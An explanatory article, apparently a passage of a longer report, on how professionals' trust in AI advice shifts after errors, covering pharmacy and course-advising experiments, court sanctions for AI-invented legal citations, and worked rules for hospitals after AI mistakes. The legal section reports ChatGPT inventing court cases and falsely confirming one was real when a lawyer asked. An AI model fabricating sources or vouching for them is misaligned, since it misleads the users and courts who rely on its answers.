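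The AI sometimes rejected a correct pill and sometimes passed a wrong one. The table shows the average change in trust after each kind of error, with the number of ratings in brackets. One kind of error is much rarer than the other in the paper's results.

| How the pharmacist met the AI's error | Rarer kind of error | Commoner kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| It contradicted their correct decision | −18.1 (68) | −9.0 (769) |
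| It was on display before they decided | −16.0 (76) | −12.8 (800) |
| It matched their own mistake | −11.1 (22) | −11.5 (29) |

Kim, Rowell and colleagues conclude that an AI loses the most trust when it wrongly challenges an expert who was right, and the least when the expert made the same mistake. The rarer errors fit that conclusion, but the more common ones do not, and the researchers found no significant effect of timing for those. The conclusion also depends on pharmacists' own decisions, which the researchers could not assign at random. A pharmacist who makes the same mistake as the AI is probably looking at a harder picture, and a mistake on a hard picture should reduce trust less anyway.

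It isn't clear which kind of error was rarer. The paper says it was the rejection of a correct pill. But the researchers planned 16 wrongful rejections and only 5 wrongful approvals in every 100 trials, and the results contain about ten times as many wrongful approvals as wrongful rejections. The paper may have swapped the two labels. If it did, trust fell most after the more dangerous error, in which the AI approved a wrong pill that the pharmacist had correctly rejected. If it didn't, trust fell most after false alarms, which only took up some of the pharmacist's time. We therefore can't tell from the data whether pharmacists lose more trust after dangerous errors than after harmless ones.

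The larger change in trust after errors than after successes is easier to justify. Trust changed by an average of 15.8 points after an error and 3.0 after a right answer, a ratio of about five to one. Under Bayes' rule, someone whose trust matched the AI's 79% accuracy should show a ratio of nearly four to one, so the pharmacists overreacted much less than it appears from the raw figures. The changes also became smaller as errors accumulated, as they should.

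The researchers had lowered the AI's accuracy from 98.5% by choosing more of the pictures it got wrong. A more accurate AI would make fewer errors, but most of its alarms could still be false. Suppose that 1% of vials contain the wrong medicine and the AI judges 98.5% of both right and wrong vials correctly. In 10,000 vials, it would catch about 99 of the 100 wrong ones and raise about 149 false alarms, so three in five alarms would be false. A pharmacist who ignored the alarms for that reason would save perhaps an hour or two of rechecking but miss the AI's warnings about 99 wrong vials.

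Whether clinicians should see an AI's advice before or after making their own diagnosis is still an open question. Kim, Rowell and colleagues cite one study in which physicians diagnosed more accurately if they saw the advice afterwards, and another in which veterinary radiologists did better if they saw it first. The radiologists who made their own diagnosis first seldom changed it. An independent first judgement is useful only if people are willing to revise it, so a hospital that shows the advice second also needs to decide who settles a disagreement.

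### Who loses trust when a professional uses AI

Patients and clients often see only the professional, who may or may not have used an AI. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) examines how people divide their trust between the professional and the AI. In the experiment, 157 participants played students choosing courses with the help of a human advisor. For some, the advisor missed an invalid course, then either found the mistake in a rule book, asked an AI to check the schedule, or received an automatic warning from the AI. Every student ended up with a valid schedule.

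The mistake lowered trust in the human advisor, and seeing the AI correct it did not raise trust in the AI. Without AI, participants' willingness to use the advisor again was 2.0 points lower on a seven-point scale if the advisor had made the mistake than if not. This gap was 1.2 points when the advisor had asked the AI for a check and 0.6 points when the AI had stepped in automatically. The smaller gaps with AI suggest that a visible safeguard reduces the effect of a mistake, but with only 22 to 29 people in each group, the differences could be due to chance.

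Blaming the advisor was reasonable, since the advisor had made the mistake. It is odder that the AI got no credit, because catching an invalid course showed that it could find errors. Approving a valid schedule would not have shown this, since an AI that approves everything would do the same. But participants saw the AI catch only one error and couldn't check its other work.

The AI in this experiment was always right, so the results don't show how clients would divide the blame if a professional passed on an AI's mistake. The stakes were also modest, since a student with an invalid schedule loses less than a patient given the wrong medicine. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues warn against assuming that the effects would be as strong in medicine or law. Courts have made clear whom they hold responsible when a lawyer passes on an AI's mistake.

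### Invented citations in court

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier cases, and chatbots sometimes invent cases. In 2023, in Mata v. Avianca, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had replied that it was. Asking the same chatbot again was not a reliable check, because the fault that led it to invent a case could also lead it to confirm that the case was real.

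Courts could already punish this under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which makes lawyers who sign a filing responsible for having made a reasonable inquiry into its legal claims. Some judges have gone further and require lawyers to disclose that they used AI or to certify that they checked its output. The American Bar Association's 2024 guidance comes close to the checking threshold, saying that how much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task.

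Court penalties for false citations vary a good deal. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers broke professional conduct rules with a brief that cited invented authorities. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them but did not fine the third, the local counsel, who had received the brief at the last minute and accepted responsibility for its errors. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a judge who ended a case as a sanction for a New York lawyer's false citations, then ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them. Human Resources Director's *Lawyer's fake citations draw sanctions in retaliation appeal* (2026) covers an appeals court that only suspected AI was behind the citations, but still sanctioned the lawyer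 and referred them for possible discipline.

Even the smaller penalty makes checking worthwhile. Suppose looking up a citation takes five minutes of a lawyer's time, worth $25. If a false citation always led to a $3,000 fine, the lawyer should check whenever the chance that the citation is invented is above one in 120. With a $39,000 penalty, the threshold is one in 1,560. A lawyer who had used a chatbot for a year and never caught it inventing a case would still have good reason to look up the next case it cited.

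The incentive to check is much weaker if courts and opponents notice only a tenth of false citations. The $3,000 fine then justifies checking a citation only when the chance that it is invented is above one in 12. The client can lose the case even if the lawyer isn't fined, so a lawyer who considers only the fine will check too little.

The fines have not ended the problem, since courts were still imposing them in late 2026, but lawyers may still be checking more than before. The Delaware brief dated from the previous year, so even a recent penalty can concern a filing made before much of the publicity. The number of cases could also rise while the average lawyer checks more carefully, because more lawyers now use AI and opponents have learned to look for its mistakes. To test whether sanctions work, researchers would need to look up the citations in a random sample of filings from each year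 and compare the percentage of citations that do not exist.

Checking whether a case exists is quick and almost certain to reveal an invented one, so this problem should be easier to solve than most in medicine. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes research in which people deferred more to an AI when its output was harder to check, yet these lawyers followed it when checking took minutes. A chatbot may also misdescribe a real case, which only reading the case will reveal.

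### Choosing a rule after an error

After a serious error, an institution can stop using the AI, restrict it to tasks it has tested well on, require independent checks, or log errors and retest the AI after each update. The best choice depends on how many errors it would prevent and how much good advice would be lost.

Suppose a hospital department uses an AI on 1,000 cases. The AI is wrong on 2% of the 900 routine cases and 30% of the 100 unusual ones, a total of 48 errors. The department's doctors, working alone, would be wrong on 10% of the routine cases and 20% of the unusual ones. An independent check corrects 80% of the AI's errors but also replaces 3% of its right answers with wrong ones.

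| Rule | AI errors stopped | Right AI answers lost | Wrong decisions in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow every answer | 0 | 0 | 48 |
| Stop using the AI | 48 | 952 | 110 |
| Use it only on routine cases | 30 | 70 | 38 |
| Check every answer | 38 | 29 | 38 |
| Check only the unusual cases | 24 | 2 | 26 |

Stopping is the only rule that removes every AI error, but it leads to more than twice as many wrong decisions as following every answer. A short pause is still sensible if the department suspects a new fault and doesn't know how far it extends. If the department sees 50 cases a day, each day without the AI adds about three wrong decisions, which may be acceptable while it looks for the fault. A long pause is harder to justify unless the AI's overall error rate has risen above 11%, the doctors' own rate. The doctors may also perform worse without AI than they did before it arrived, because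 they are out of practice. Medical Economics mentions evidence that endoscopists' own skills declined after they had worked with AI.

Restricting the AI to routine cases works well here because it is worse than the doctors on unusual ones. If it were better than the doctors on both, the restriction would cause more wrong diagnoses than it prevented. Microsoft's results suggest that MAI-DxO is better than generalists on both. The restriction also depends on the department recognising unusual cases before it knows the diagnosis. If the department treats half of them as routine, the restriction prevents 15 errors instead of 30.

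Checking every answer does no better than restricting the AI, and on routine cases the checks correct 14 errors but introduce 26. The department could avoid most of that harm by sending disagreements to a third person instead of letting the checker overrule the AI. By contrast, a lawyer who looks up a citation will almost never reject a real case, so lawyers can check every citation and lose hardly any good advice.

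A glance by a busy clinician is a much worse check than the one in the example. If the department's doctors rejected wrong and right advice at the same rates as the clinicians in Choudhury and colleagues' experiment, they would stop 24 of the AI's 48 errors and reject 157 right answers. The clinicians in the experiment were probably less sceptical than their rejection rates suggest, because the researchers counted missing responses as rejections, which made up about a tenth of the total, and one of the two groups had only 45 seconds for each case.

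Logging can prevent later errors of the same kind, though not the first. It doesn't require the department to discard any good advice, so it can be combined with any of the other rules. A useful log records the version of the AI, the type of case, how the error was discovered and whether it reached a patient. It should also count the cases in which the AI was right, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a high error count reflects an unreliable system or a heavily used one. Errors that someone caught in time belong in the log too, because the next one may reach a patient.

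Retesting after each update matters even if the product keeps its name. IT之家 reports that much of MAI-DxO's improvement came from the AI models underneath it, and that it performed best with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The test should include plenty of the cases where a mistake would be most harmful, even if they are rare in practice. If an update introduces a fault that affects 1% of answers, a test of 100 random cases has a 37% chance of missing it, and a test of 300 has a 5% chance.

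The department should also decide in advance how many errors would trigger a pause, so that it doesn't have to choose in the days after a frightening mistake. For example, it could pause the AI on routine cases if a random sample of 100 contained six or more errors. If the AI's error rate were still 2%, this rule would trigger a pause less than 2% of the time. If the rate had risen to 10%, no better than the doctors' rate, it would trigger one 94% of the time. Some errors, such as recommending a drug that the patient's record lists as a dangerous allergy, would be so rare in a sound system that one should be enough to start an investigation. The department could then suspend the AI's advice on prescriptions while looking for the cause, but keep using the AI to read scans.
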